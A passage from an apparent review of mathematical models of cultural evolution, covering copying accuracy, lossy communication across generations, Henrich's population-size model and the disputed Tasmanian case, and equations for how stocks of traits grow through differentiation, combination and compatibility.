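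Andersson and Törnberg cite the Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland, about 400 Inuit who made a harpoon with 36 parts, and a 2013 experiment by Derex and colleagues in which performance rose with group size at first but slipped between groups of 8 and groups of 16. Both fit their model better than one in which technology improves steadily with population, but an experiment with at most 16 people per group can't show what happens among thousands.

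The levelling-off also depends on the assumption that losses grow exponentially with complexity. This assumption is reasonable if one mistake ruins the whole skill, but less so if learners can fix mistakes one at a time. Andersson and Törnberg had no data on how copying ability varies between people, so they based this variation on the spread of IQ scores. The model includes only one skill, so it doesn't test whether a larger population can hold more skills.

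### A limited channel between generations

An understanding of how the world works can be roughly right, which makes it harder to count than even a craft with many steps. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) measures copying by how many bits of information get from one person to the next. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

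In a simple example, a large bag of stones is 70% red, 20% green and 10% blue, but the learners don't know these proportions. The first learner draws one stone, forms a belief about the mix and passes that belief to the next learner, who draws another stone, and so on for 20 generations. A belief is three numbers, in effect counts of the colours seen so far, and a learner who knows nothing starts with (1, 1, 1). If every learner passes on their belief perfectly, the last one knows as much as someone who has drawn 20 stones.

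Prystawski and colleagues limited how many bits could pass between neighbours in the chain. For each limit, they computed the code that distorts beliefs least on average. The counts go up to about 20, so there are about 8,000 possible beliefs, and specifying one exactly takes about 13 bits.

With fewer than about 6 or 7 bits, the chain did worse than a person learning alone. At zero bits, every learner receives the same message whatever the previous one believed, usually (4, 4, 4), a fairly confident belief that the three colours are equally common. After drawing one red stone, a learner who starts from (4, 4, 4) estimates the share of red at 5/13, or 38%, while someone who starts from (1, 1, 1) estimates it at 2/4, or 50%, which is closer to the truth. After 20 generations, chains that passed 2 or 3 bits did even worse than chains that passed none.

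Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy typically dropped for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off. The code conveyed some beliefs well but rarely conveyed others. When a chain's further progress depended on a belief that the code rarely conveyed, the next learner received something vaguer or wrong, and the gain disappeared.

Above about 10 bits, learners improved steadily from one generation to the next and did almost as well as with perfect communication. Most of the benefit came within a range of a few bits, and Prystawski and colleagues conclude that a small improvement in communication could have produced a large difference between humans and other animals. The previous section's result on the lifetimes of traits is consistent with this conclusion.

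The harm at low rates depends on learners trusting whatever they receive. Someone who knew the messages were nearly worthless would ignore them, and Prystawski and colleagues expect real animals to rely on their own experience in such cases. The harm also depends on the true mix. When they changed it to 50%, 25% and 25%, closer to equal shares, even very poor communication beat learning alone, because the distortion happened to push beliefs in the right direction. The main pattern held when each learner made two observations, and when the code gave more weight to beliefs based on few observations.

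Choosing whom to learn from can offset part of the loss. When learners strongly preferred people with accurate beliefs, about 2 bits were enough for some progress. Intermediate communication rates could then produce faster learning than high rates, although the chains often hit a plateau after a few generations. Poor communication tends to make beliefs overconfident, and strict selection keeps those that happen to be confident and right.

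The finding that copying needs to be only fairly good is compatible with Andersson's ceiling, which keeps rising as q approaches 1, because the two cases differ in how much there is to pass on. The proportions of stones in a bag never take more than about 13 bits to describe, however long the chain, and moderately accurate copying is enough for a small, fixed problem like this. A craft in Andersson's model keeps gaining steps, and a growing body of connected knowledge needs ever more accurate copying. Prystawski and colleagues describe refining one estimate as a limited form of cumulative learning compared with building new inventions on old ones.

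They also face a version of Eigen's paradox. If the first few bits make things worse, it is hard to see how social learning got started. They suggest that early social species already had enough general learning ability, evolved for other reasons, to start in the range where better communication helps. Andersson gives much the same answer for accurate teaching.

Prystawski and colleagues also prove a general result by extending Fano's inequality, a theorem from information theory about picking the right answer from a list. If someone has much less information than they need to identify the answer, they must be wrong at least a certain fraction of the time, whatever method they use. For example, identifying one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits, and someone with only 4 bits will be wrong at least half the time.

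The extended version applies this to a whole chain of learners. It calculates two totals. The first is the information that learners pass to one another over all generations. The second is the information about the answer that the first learner starts with, plus what each new observation adds. The smaller total sets a minimum error rate for the last learner. The first total overstates what the last learner can receive from the chain, because it adds up every message and the last learner receives only one. If each generation passes on 5 bits, the last learner receives at most 5 bits, even after a thousand generations. With perfect communication this limit disappears, and what the chain can learn depends on how much each new observation adds to what its members already know.

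## Why small populations can lose difficult skills

A skill can decay because fewer people are trying to learn it, even if copying accuracy stays the same. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) derives this result from a model of average skill.

### Learning from the best

The skill level z might be how straight a person can make an arrow shaft. In each generation, N learners all copy the master, the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short of the master by an amount α, but results vary because some learners misunderstand what they see, some experiment and some are lucky. The parameter β measures how widely the results spread. Occasionally a learner surpasses the master. The best learner becomes the next master, even if less skilled than the old one.

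Henrich draws the learners' skills from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve peaks at α below the master's skill. The average learner is 0.577β above the peak, and the best of N learners is, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above it.

The master is therefore β ln N better than the average person of the same generation. When the next generation copies that master, its peak lies α below the master and its average lies 0.577β above the peak. Adding these steps gives the change in average skill per generation:

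Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill neither rises nor falls when this is zero, which happens at the critical population size,

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to learn. The last three columns of the table give the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| α/β | Critical size N* | 5,000 learners | 1,000 learners | 500 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
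| 7 | 620 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| 9 | 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.5 | −2.2 |

With 5,000 learners, all three skills improve. With 1,000, the easiest still improves, though more slowly, while the other two decay. The skills differ in how often a learner matches the master. A learner has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of doing so when α/β is 7, and about 1 in 8,100 when it is 9. Among 1,000 learners, at least one matches the master of the easier skill in about 60% of generations, but the master of the harder skill in only 12%. In the other 88%, the next generation learns from someone less skilled than that master.

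Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, describes an archery school where a grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices. The typical novice reaches 30, so α, the gap between teacher and typical novice, is 120. If β, the spread in novices' scores, is 20, then α/β is 6 and N*, the number of learners needed to maintain the skill, is about 230. The best of the 1,000 students will score about 180 on average and become the next grandmaster. In a class of 10, the best student will score only about 88 on average, so the next class will start with a much weaker teacher.

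All improvement in this model comes from variation in copying. If α and β are both zero, copying is exact, as when a computer copies a file. Everyone becomes as good as the master, and skill stays at that level however many people there are. If β is zero but α is not, skill falls by α every generation in a population of any size.

Better copying doesn't necessarily lower the critical size. Teaching that halved both the typical shortfall (α) and the variation (β) would not change N*, and skill would change in the same direction at half the speed. To lower N*, teaching has to reduce α by a larger proportion than β. This is an odd feature for a measure of difficulty. As Vaesen (2012) points out in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, two skills can have the same α/β even if learners come very close to the master in one and fall far short in the other.

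The model predicts whether average skill will rise or fall, but not where it will stop. In the simulations in Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9*, average skill changes in a straight line for as long as the program runs. With α = 30 and β = 15, the critical population size N* is 4.15, so a population of four keeps losing skill and a population of five keeps gaining it. Real skills can't fall below zero, and most presumably get harder to improve as they advance.

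Many people learn crafts from their parents rather than from the most skilled person around. When Henrich added this to his model, change slowed but the critical population size, N*, stayed the same. However, his formula for this case assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If children also tended to fall short of their parents, only learners who copied the most skilled person would have much chance of matching that person's skill. If half of all learners copied that person, N* would roughly double.

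### Tasmania after the sea rose

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea covered the land bridge and left their descendants on an island 200 kilometres from the mainland. When Europeans began arriving in the 18th century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, the simplest technology of any people known at the time, according to Henrich. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, multi-pronged fishing spears and sewn-bark canoes.

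Some of these differences may reflect things the Tasmanians never had, but others look like losses. Bone tools on the island date back at least 18,000 years. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones are plentiful in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and absent after 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. Henrich thinks Tasmanians also lost the ability to make warm clothing, because they probably used some of the bone tools to sew it.

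Henrich applies his model to Tasmania, starting from an estimate of 4,000 people at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and counts only one sex, because men and women practised different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners. Leaving out older people, who seldom take up new skills, reduces this to 800. With 800 learners, a skill lasts only if α/β is below about 7.3. He argues that before the sea rose, the Tasmanians belonged to a network of learners that extended into southern Australia and could sustain harder skills.

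In Henrich's model, some skills can improve while others decay, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat smaller and finer during the isolation. The model could also explain why nobody revived the lost skills. Chance might account for the loss of fishing gear, but the Tasmanians then had almost 4,000 years to reinvent it on an island surrounded by fish. In the model, a gifted person can reinvent a barbed spear, but their pupils make worse copies, the next generation's copies are worse still, and the spear disappears again before it leaves much trace.

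Henrich also compares the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. They lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds, yet they had bows, barbed harpoons, fishing nets and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. Useful skills seem to have vanished in other places too. The people of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early 20th century they had only flimsy bamboo rafts, although they had the materials for canoes.

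The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this account in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), where he argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. Skills take time to learn, and he thought people more likely gave some up because they had changed how they got food, or which technology they used, than because they ran out of experts. He also objected that nobody could find the single best craftsperson among thousands of people, and that Henrich's values of α/β were unrealistically high.

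Henrich replied that the assumption that learners can find the best person works against his conclusion. If learners could reach only the best person in their own band, the effective N would be smaller and skills would decay more easily, even at lower values of α/β. He cited evidence that Tasmanian groups exchanged ideas and materials. Hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island in historical times, and people along the western and northern coasts used stone from a quarry about 80 kilometres from Rocky Cape. Henrich also asked how a young Tasmanian could have known that boomerangs were not worth the trouble when nobody on the island made them.

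That is a good reply to the idea that each learner decided whether a skill was worth learning, but it does not rule out Read's explanation. Henrich accepts that people who copy successful neighbours will avoid a skill that takes too much time, without calculating anything. A craft could therefore disappear because the most successful people had stopped practising it, and the archaeological record might look much the same as if pupils had failed to learn it.

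The facts of the Tasmanian case are also disputed. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, say that archaeologists have documented the loss of only one tool, the bone point. Bone points were easy to make, and the stone tools that Tasmanians kept making were more complex, which is the reverse of what Henrich's model predicts. Apart from one site where people may have used them for nets, bone points come from extremely cold periods, when people most needed clothing. Henrich also reports that bone tools gradually got worse, but Andersson and Read say there is no evidence of this after the island was isolated.

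They also doubt that giving up fish was a mistake. According to a 1911 study, the Tasmanian diet had more than enough protein but too little carbohydrate. The main fish species found at the sites was lean, while shellfish, which Tasmanians continued to eat, contain some carbohydrate. Alternatively, the islanders may never have fished much, and the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, though Henrich notes that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

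In a comment published with Andersson and Read's article, the archaeologist Ian Gilligan objects that Tasmanian clothing can't have been inadequate, because people without enough protection from cold die within hours. He adds that there is no evidence of continuing contact between Tasmania and the mainland before the sea rose. Henrich concedes that this contact is essential to his account. If the Tasmanians were already isolated, the rising sea did not reduce their pool of learners as Henrich supposes.

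The slow pace of the decline is also hard to reconcile with the model. Bone tools dwindled over about 4,500 years, or 180 generations of 25 years. With 800 learners and α/β at 8, average skill falls by 0.74β per generation, or more than 130β over that period, although the gap between a master and a typical pupil is only 8β. The decline could be this slow if α/β was barely above the threshold, or if the skill became easier to learn as it became cruder. Andersson and Read note that this second possibility could stop the decline before the skill disappeared, because α would fall until the remaining people could sustain it. Henrich expects a similar end point, with simpler tools replacing complex ones, but he keeps α fixed in his equations.

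The Tasmanian record only weakly supports Henrich's model. Tasmanians lost some technology after they became isolated, but it is unclear how much, whether the lost items were the hardest to make, and whether people still wanted them.

### Groups linked by migration

A larger pool of learners might also explain technological gains. *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) models Henrich's copying process in many groups that exchange migrants. The model was meant to explain why people who were already anatomically modern began, at different times in different regions, to make art, ornaments, musical instruments, fine stone blades and tools of bone and ivory.

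In this model, each child first learns from a parent, with the same shortfall and random variation as in Henrich's model. The child may then learn from an adult who is more skilled than the child has become. The chance of choosing each such adult is proportional to the difference in skill, and the child keeps the new version only if it is better. People also move between groups. More migration had the same effect on skill as a larger single population, because it brought more varied skills into each group.

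The anthropology blog Dienekes (2009) carried a summary of the other results. Groups with high and low skill could coexist for long periods, depending on local population density and migration. Powell and colleagues then used genetic estimates of past population sizes to compare Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They found that all three regions had about the same population density at the time their inhabitants began to show modern behaviour. They also cited evidence that density fell in sub-Saharan Africa, for climatic reasons, around the time such behaviour temporarily disappeared there.

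If this explanation is right, the change did not require an improvement in the human brain. The matching densities are suggestive, but they come from only three regions, and genetic estimates of population size are rough. Better hunting tools can also feed more people, so the tools could have caused the population growth instead. The explanation also depends heavily on how learners choose their teachers.

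### Changing the assumptions

Vaesen first replaced Henrich's Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thinner upper tail. Very good copies are rarer under this curve, so population size still matters, but extra learners help less. With Henrich's distribution, the largest average shortfall that luck can make up for falls from 8.5β to 6.9β when 5,000 learners become 1,000. With a normal distribution of the same variance, it falls only from 4.7β to 4.2β. Explaining a given loss of skill therefore requires a larger drop in population.

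The same comparison shows that the exact values of N* are unreliable. A skill that needs 5,000 learners under the bell curve needs only about 110 under the Gumbel distribution, and Vaesen notes that nobody knows which distribution crafts such as arrow-making follow. Henrich's qualitative result holds under both distributions and under a third that Henrich tried, but a claim that some craft requires 1,000 people rather than 100 depends on which distribution is assumed.

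Vaesen's second test concerned how learners choose teachers. Henrich wanted to explain a loss of skill, so he could reasonably assume that learners always find the best teacher. If skill decays even then, it will decay faster when they choose badly. Powell and colleagues wanted to explain a gain, which is easier to produce when learners strongly prefer skilled teachers, so a demanding test would use learners who choose poorly.

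When Vaesen made learners in Powell and colleagues' model choose their second teacher at random, population size made almost no difference, except in very small groups. When learners preferred teachers of typical skill, it made no difference. Even with the original preference for skilled teachers, groups of 250 and 1,000 sustained nearly the same level of skill. This seems to be because learners spread themselves across all the adults who are more skilled than they are. A larger group has more such adults, so its best member gets no more pupils than the best member of a small group. In Henrich's model, by contrast, every additional learner copies the most skilled member.

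People probably do better than choosing their teachers at random. In laboratory experiments, Western participants tend to copy those who succeed, and a study of Fijian villagers found that they prefer to learn from people with prestige. But there is also evidence that people conform to what most others do, and no one knows which tendency was stronger 40,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues' explanation works only if learners could recognise skilled teachers and gain access to them, and if populations were small enough for extra people to matter.

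Access to teachers may matter more than total population size. Andersson and Read describe a 2013 re-analysis by Baldini in which learners had limited networks of acquaintances. The size of these networks and the rate of copying errors mattered much more than total population. Baldini found a strong effect of total population only when innovations were rare and easy to copy. Under those conditions, the supply of new ideas is the main limit on progress, and more people produce more ideas.

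In a 2012 model by Kobayashi and Aoki, total population mattered less when people learned within partly separate networks, while the rate of innovation and the links between people mattered more. Kobayashi and Aoki also found that when generations overlap, a skill needs far fewer people than Henrich's formula suggests.

### Skills whose parts affect one another

Henrich represents a difficult skill by a large shortfall, but a skill can also be difficult because changing one part affects the others. A heavier arrowhead may need a stiffer shaft, which in turn needs a stronger bow. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) asked whether large populations are still better at maintaining such skills.

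The simulation represents a technique as a string of ones and zeros, where each digit stands for one of two ways to do a part of the job. Each part contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, and the technique's quality is the average of these contributions. A part's contribution depends on how people do that part and a certain number of others. A single copying error changes only one contribution if no parts interact, but replaces every contribution with a new random number if they all do.

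Suppose a technique has 50 parts and learners copy each one correctly 99% of the time. Each learner then has a 39.5% chance of making at least one error. If all the parts interact, one error is enough to reduce an excellent technique to roughly average quality, even if the error improves the part that changed.

Querbes and colleagues compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations, using 200 randomly generated sets of contributions for each setting. Learners chose teachers with probability proportional to the quality of their techniques. The larger population did better when techniques had few parts and interactions and learners made few copying errors, but its advantage disappeared as these increased. For techniques with 50 parts, each affected by 30 others, even a population of 10,000 did not do significantly better than one of 10.

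One reason is that small errors ruined good techniques, which made them hard to keep. Another is that learners struggled to recognise good teachers, because averaging over many interacting parts made most techniques about equally good. When learners could always identify the best teacher, the larger population kept its advantage in most cases, but not when copying was very inaccurate.

Learners in the main simulation only slightly preferred better teachers. A teacher whose technique scored 0.6 was only 20% more likely to attract a given pupil than one who scored 0.5. Real apprentices might notice that one bowmaker's arrows regularly hit the target and choose that person. The result therefore depends on poor choice of teachers as well as on interactions, and doesn't show that population size is irrelevant to intricate technology. It does mean we can't assume that more people will always help.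 Querbes and colleagues think the available evidence can't settle which kind of complexity increased when modern behaviour appeared.

### Whether foragers live near the limit

Henrich's equation describes how well people perform one skill, but his conclusion is about which skills a society keeps. The step from one to the other, which Andersson and Read call informal, requires a society to have some skills close to the most difficult level its population can sustain. Suppose a population of 20,000 has only skills that each need 20 people. Cutting that population to 5,000 would endanger none of them, and doubling it to 40,000 would make none of them more secure.

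Andersson and Read think most forager societies are in this position. Forager groups usually contain tens of people and must support themselves, so almost any adult must be able to learn the necessary skills. A craft that only one learner in 1,000 could master would be of little use to a band of 30. Complicated crafts also take long, close contact with a teacher, so visits between bands may spread an idea without passing on the skill. On this view, whether a difficult skill survives depends on the size of the group that lives together, not on the wider network of thousands.

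The Angmaksalik, the 400 or so Greenland Inuit with the 36-part harpoon, are a good test of Henrich's model. They were isolated enough to remain genetically distinct from other Inuit, and had only about 80 learners if counted as he did for Tasmania. By his formula, 80 learners can sustain skills with α/β up to about 5, compared with 7.3 for the Tasmanians. The harpoon would have to be easier to learn than the bone points the Tasmanians supposedly could not maintain. Andersson and Read report that Henrich has since accepted that the complexity of Inuit tools reflects their environment rather than the number of learners.

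They distinguish two versions of the claim about population. In the strong version, population size is the main driver of cultural complexity. In the weak version, the number of learners is one influence among several, along with copying fidelity, teaching, and the risks people face in getting food. They reject the strong version, partly because surveys of forager toolkits show no consistent relation with population. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) likewise argued that the models of Henrich and of Powell and colleagues do not support demographic explanations of the archaeological record.

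Losing learners can make a skill decay when learners can identify good teachers and the skill is near the limit of what the group can learn. This weak version of the claim is the only one that survives the tests. It holds for several distributions of luck and doesn't require anyone to become less intelligent. But nobody has estimated α and β for a real craft, so archaeologists can't use the model to work out which skills a particular society should have lost. The case that population growth caused modern behaviour is weaker still, because it requires learners who were good at choosing teachers, and the benefit of extra people levels off at a few hundred.

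Andersson and Read suggest that the model may be more useful for societies with specialised crafts. If 6,000 people all learn to make bows, the best bowmaker has 6,000 potential successors. If the same people are split equally among 20 crafts, each craft has only 300 learners, about half the number that Henrich's formula requires for a skill with α/β of 7. That could be one reason specialised crafts appear only in large populations.

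## How new technology grows out of existing technology

Preserving everything its bowmakers know doesn't give a society any new technology. Enquist and colleagues argued in 2008 that copying, however accurate, can't make culture grow exponentially unless existing culture also makes people more inventive.

At a constant rate of invention, each doubling of the stock takes longer than the one before, even without losses. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, which can happen if each existing trait leads to new ones. Let δ be the average number of new traits that each existing trait leads to in a year. Then

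dx/dt = δx − λx = (δ − λ)x

and the stock grows only if δ is greater than λ. With δ = 3% and λ = 1%, it grows by 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years. With λ = 4%, it shrinks by 1% a year and halves in 69 years. Perfect copying (λ = 0) would speed up growth to 3% a year, but if δ is also zero, it only preserves what people already know.

This equation needs at least one trait to start from. If people also invent seed traits at a constant rate γ, the equation becomes dx/dt = γ + (δ − λ)x. The table shows what happens with 2 seed traits a year and a loss rate of 1%.

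| New traits per existing trait per year (δ) | Number of traits in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | Levels off at 200 |
| 0.5% | Levels off at 400 |
| 0.9% | Levels off at 2,000 |
| 1% | Grows by 2 a year without limit |
| 1.1% | Grows without limit, eventually doubling about every 690 years |

Close to the dividing line, a small change in either rate has a large effect. In a population with δ at 0.9%, technology would start growing exponentially if better teaching cut the loss rate from 1% to 0.8%. The accuracy of copying can therefore determine whether growth becomes exponential, provided that existing traits already lead to new ones.

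Existing culture can give inventors new goals as well as parts and methods to work with. The 2024 paper *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* argues that cultural evolution is powerful because new goals and new skills interact. For example, people who ride horses have a reason to invent a saddle.

The historical counts of poems, musical works and discoveries that Enquist and colleagues wanted to explain could have risen without culture making individuals more creative. If a population grows by 1% a year and each person invents at a constant rate, the number of inventions also grows by 1% a year. Farming and medicine made much of historical population growth possible, so culture would still be speeding up invention, but by adding inventors. Counts that include only surviving works also exaggerate growth, because more of the older works have been lost.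 If people write the same number of poems every year and 1% of old poems disappear each year, only 37% of those from a century ago survive, and output seems to have risen by 1% a year.

### Independent traits and chains of improvements

How fast the number of traits can grow depends on what each new trait requires. In 2011 Enquist, Ghirlanda and Eriksson compared five cases: independent traits, stepwise modification, differentiation, combination, and systems of traits that help or hinder one another. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) reports that they found different rates of growth and patterns of diversity across these cases. Simple equations can explain these differences.

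An independent trait can appear without any other trait existing first, and losing it doesn't affect the others. The total number of traits levels off at γ/λ, as in the basic balance of gains and losses. Strimling and colleagues analysed this case for a finite population in 2009, including how many people know each trait. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* gives a formula for the number of traits known by exactly a given number of people in its own model. With 100 people, 1.3 lessons per lifetime and one invention per ten lifetimes, on average 10 traits are known by only one person, about 5 by exactly five people and between 9 and 10 by exactly 20 people. Traits known by an intermediate number of people are scarcer because most new traits either disappear quickly or catch on.

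If independent traits are also gained and lost independently, chance has little effect on the total number a group has. Two groups that average 200 traits each will differ by no more than about 40 traits 95% of the time.

In stepwise modification, each version has to exist before people can make the next. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* takes an example from Enquist, Ghirlanda and Eriksson, the conjecture that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Mathematicians produced a series of partial solutions to it, each improving on the one before. Each improvement begins from the latest version, so a longer series doesn't offer more places to start. If a society has 200 crafts and improves each one once a century, it makes 2 improvements a year whether the crafts are simple or advanced. Without losses, the total number of improvements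 grows at a constant rate.

A loss can remove much more technology when each step depends on earlier ones than when traits are independent. Suppose people add 2 steps a year to a single chain, each step has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, and losing a step also destroys every step built on it. A chain of 20 steps has about a 20% chance each year of losing one, which on average removes half the chain. It therefore loses about 2 steps a year on average, as many as it gains. Because of chance fluctuations, the chain's average length is slightly lower, at about 17 steps, whereas the same rates would maintain 200 independent traits.

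That calculation assumes that people still need every earlier step, but often the new version contains everything useful in the old one. A blacksmith who makes the improved trade axe can forget the plain one. If people lose the latest improvement, they may only fall back to the version before it.

### One trait with many descendants

In differentiation, one trait gives rise to several others and remains in use. A potter who can make a bowl may work out how to make a jug, a lamp and a cooking pot. Each new trait needs only one existing trait as a starting point, and any trait can be one, so new traits appear at a rate proportional to the total number of traits. This gives the exponential equation, dx/dt = (δ − λ)x.

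If potters forget how to make bowls, they can still make lamps, but nobody will develop anything else from the bowl. Early losses matter most because they can end a whole line of descent. If δ, the rate at which each trait gives rise to new ones, is greater than λ, the rate at which each trait is lost, the chance that a trait and all its descendants eventually disappear is λ/δ. When λ is 1%, that chance is one in three if δ is 3%, and 83% if δ is 1.2%, even though the average number of traits grows in both cases.

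Luck also has a lasting effect on the groups that survive, because a group that gets a few extra traits early has more to build on later. Suppose two groups start with one trait each, gain and lose traits at the same rates, and both avoid losing everything. In the long run, there is an even chance that one will have at least three times as many traits as the other. A large difference between two toolkits therefore doesn't have to mean that one society copied better, invented more or had more people.

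### Combination

Combination requires two existing traits. *A systems approach to cultural evolution* (Buskell, Enquist and Jansson, 2019) gives the example of tin, which is combined with copper to make an alloy for weapons and cookware, and with mercury to make an amalgam for silvering mirrors. A society that knows how to obtain tin can use it in both, and will find more uses for it as it learns to work more metals.

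With x traits there are x(x − 1)/2 possible pairs, or roughly x²/2. If each pair has the same small chance of producing something new in a year, the number of new traits rises with the square of the total. A simplified illustration is

dx/dt = ρx² − λx

where ρ is half the yearly chance that a given pair produces a new trait. The two terms are equal at x = λ/ρ. With λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001, this dividing line is at 50 traits, where people gain 2.5 traits a year and lose 2.5. With 40 traits they gain 1.6 and lose 2, so the culture shrinks. With 60 they gain 3.6 and lose 3, so it grows, and the growth accelerates.

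| Years | Starting with 40 traits | Starting with 50 | Starting with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 50 | 69 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 91 |
| 30 | 24 | 50 | 198 |
| 35 | 21 | 50 | 1,222 |

In reality, a culture with exactly 50 traits would soon move above or below that number by chance. Losing one of the 50 removes 2% of the traits but 4% of the possible pairs. Combinations that people have already made may survive, but not if they still need the lost ingredient, as bronze needs tin.

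Better retention lowers the dividing line. If the loss rate fell from 5% to 3%, the line would move from 50 traits to 30, and the culture with 40 would grow instead of shrinking. The effect is stronger than in the basic equation, where the same change would raise the number of traits by two-thirds.

A culture that starts with no traits would never reach the dividing line by combination alone. Suppose people also invent 0.4 seed traits a year, or two every five years. The culture then settles at 10 traits and would have to reach 40 before growth takes off. If people invent more than 0.625 seed traits a year, the culture grows from zero without limit.

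Enquist and colleagues suggested in 2008 that an increase in individual creativity may have been the first step in the origin of human culture, because natural selection can't favour a talent for copying when there is nothing worth copying. The combination equation is consistent with this idea but doesn't require it. With 0.4 seed traits a year, either more invention or a cut in the loss rate from 5% to just under 4% removes the barrier, so the case for creativity coming first depends on the argument about natural selection rather than on these growth rates.

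A study of US patents by Youn and colleagues, cited by Miu and Morgan, found that combining existing technologies is a key process in innovation. Miu and Morgan compared combination with modification in a simulation. Each person had a technique with ten steps and ten options for each step. The payoff from a step fell if its option differed from those chosen for the two steps before it. A difference of one option from one earlier step reduced the payoff by 2% in the easy version, 39% in the moderate version and nearly 100% in the hard version.

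On easy tasks, people did about equally well by refining what they inherited or by mixing parts of different techniques. On hard tasks, populations did best when their members were very good at working things out for themselves but rarely did so, and mostly recombined what others knew. All the techniques had ten steps, so these results concern how good a technique becomes rather than how many traits a society accumulates.

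### Why growth runs away on paper

Read literally, the exponential equation turns 100 traits into nearly 50 billion in a thousand years at 2% a year. The combination equation goes further. A culture that starts above the dividing line with x₀ traits reaches infinity after

t = (1/λ) × ln[x₀/(x₀ − λ/ρ)]

years. Starting with 60 traits, that takes 36 years, and starting with 100 it takes 14. The reason is that each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

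The equation omits the time it takes to try combinations. A society with 1,000 traits has 499,500 pairs, most of which are probably useless. In the illustration, each pair has a 0.2% chance of success a year. If people can try only 5,000 pairs a year, growth follows the equation up to about 100 traits, which form 4,950 pairs. After that, they gain at most 10 traits a year, however many they already have. With a loss rate of 5%, the total levels off at 200. Limited time for experiments therefore brings back the plateau of the basic equation.

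The equations also leave out the time people need to learn what earlier generations knew, which Mesoudi argues can cap the growth of culture. And they assume that old traits stay in use. If a combination replaces one of the traits it came from, the total doesn't change, and if it replaces both, the total falls by one. Technology can then keep improving without the number of traits going up.

Technology also requires materials, energy and upkeep. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, argue that earlier models have a built-in bias toward endless growth. In the models they surveyed, improvements come only from adding traits, so growth continues as long as people gain traits faster than they lose them. But a society may also solve a problem by keeping its existing methods or simplifying them.

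One simulation represents a society's culture as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as another. A culture of 1110 facing needs of 1010 is a 75% match, because one of the four digits differs. Better matches and more ambitious needs produce more resources, but a more complex culture takes more resources to maintain. The society uses its resources to alter, shorten or lengthen both strings.

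In the vast majority of cases, societies ran out of resources and could no longer change. Growth continued only when people adapted their culture to their needs and their needs to what their culture could do, with enough random change to keep the match between them from becoming fixed. How rare such growth is presumably depends on the resource demands Winters and Charbonneau chose, which aren't based on measurements of real societies. Their result still shows that when culture takes resources to maintain, inventing things faster than they are lost isn't enough to sustain growth.

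### Traits that help or hinder one another

In the fifth case, the effect of a new trait depends on which others are already present. The Tyva, herders in southern Siberia, make offerings of food, tobacco and money at stone cairns that mark the edges of pastures. A plausible explanation, described by Buskell and colleagues, is that these offerings show respect for local rules and so reduce tension over shared grazing land. Herding gives people a reason to keep the ritual, which in turn makes herding easier. If one disappeared, the other might be harder to maintain. But when traits compete, losing one can make room for another.

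As few as four traits can form two separate cultures. Buskell and colleagues simulated a population in which four traits, A, B, C and D, began equally common. A and B made each other easier to acquire, as did C and D, but each pair hindered the other. Eventually most people had either A and B or C and D, although neither pair was better.

Jansson, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling cultural systems and selective filters*, extended this to 100 people and a pool of 100,000 possible traits. They made each pair of traits either compatible (+1) or incompatible (−1) at random. At every step, each person meets another, looks at one of that person's traits and works out s, its average compatibility with the traits they already have. They copy it with probability

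1/(1 + e^(−10s))

Someone with ten traits who encounters another that fits six of them and conflicts with four has s = 0.2 and an 88% chance of copying it. If it fits four and conflicts with six, the chance is 12%. People also pick up random new traits from the pool, about one for every ten lifetimes, and newborns with no traits replace those who die.

When most traits were incompatible, the population ended up with a small culture that most people shared. When more were compatible, the culture was larger and people differed more. Incompatibility limits growth because each trait a person adds makes the next harder to accept, even if learning takes no time or effort. Suppose only 20% of pairs are compatible. A random new trait has a 5.8% chance of fitting more than half of a person's traits if they have five, but only a 0.06% chance if they have 20. If 60% of pairs are compatible, the chance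 rises from 68% with five traits to 76% with 20, so new traits don't become harder to accept as the culture grows.

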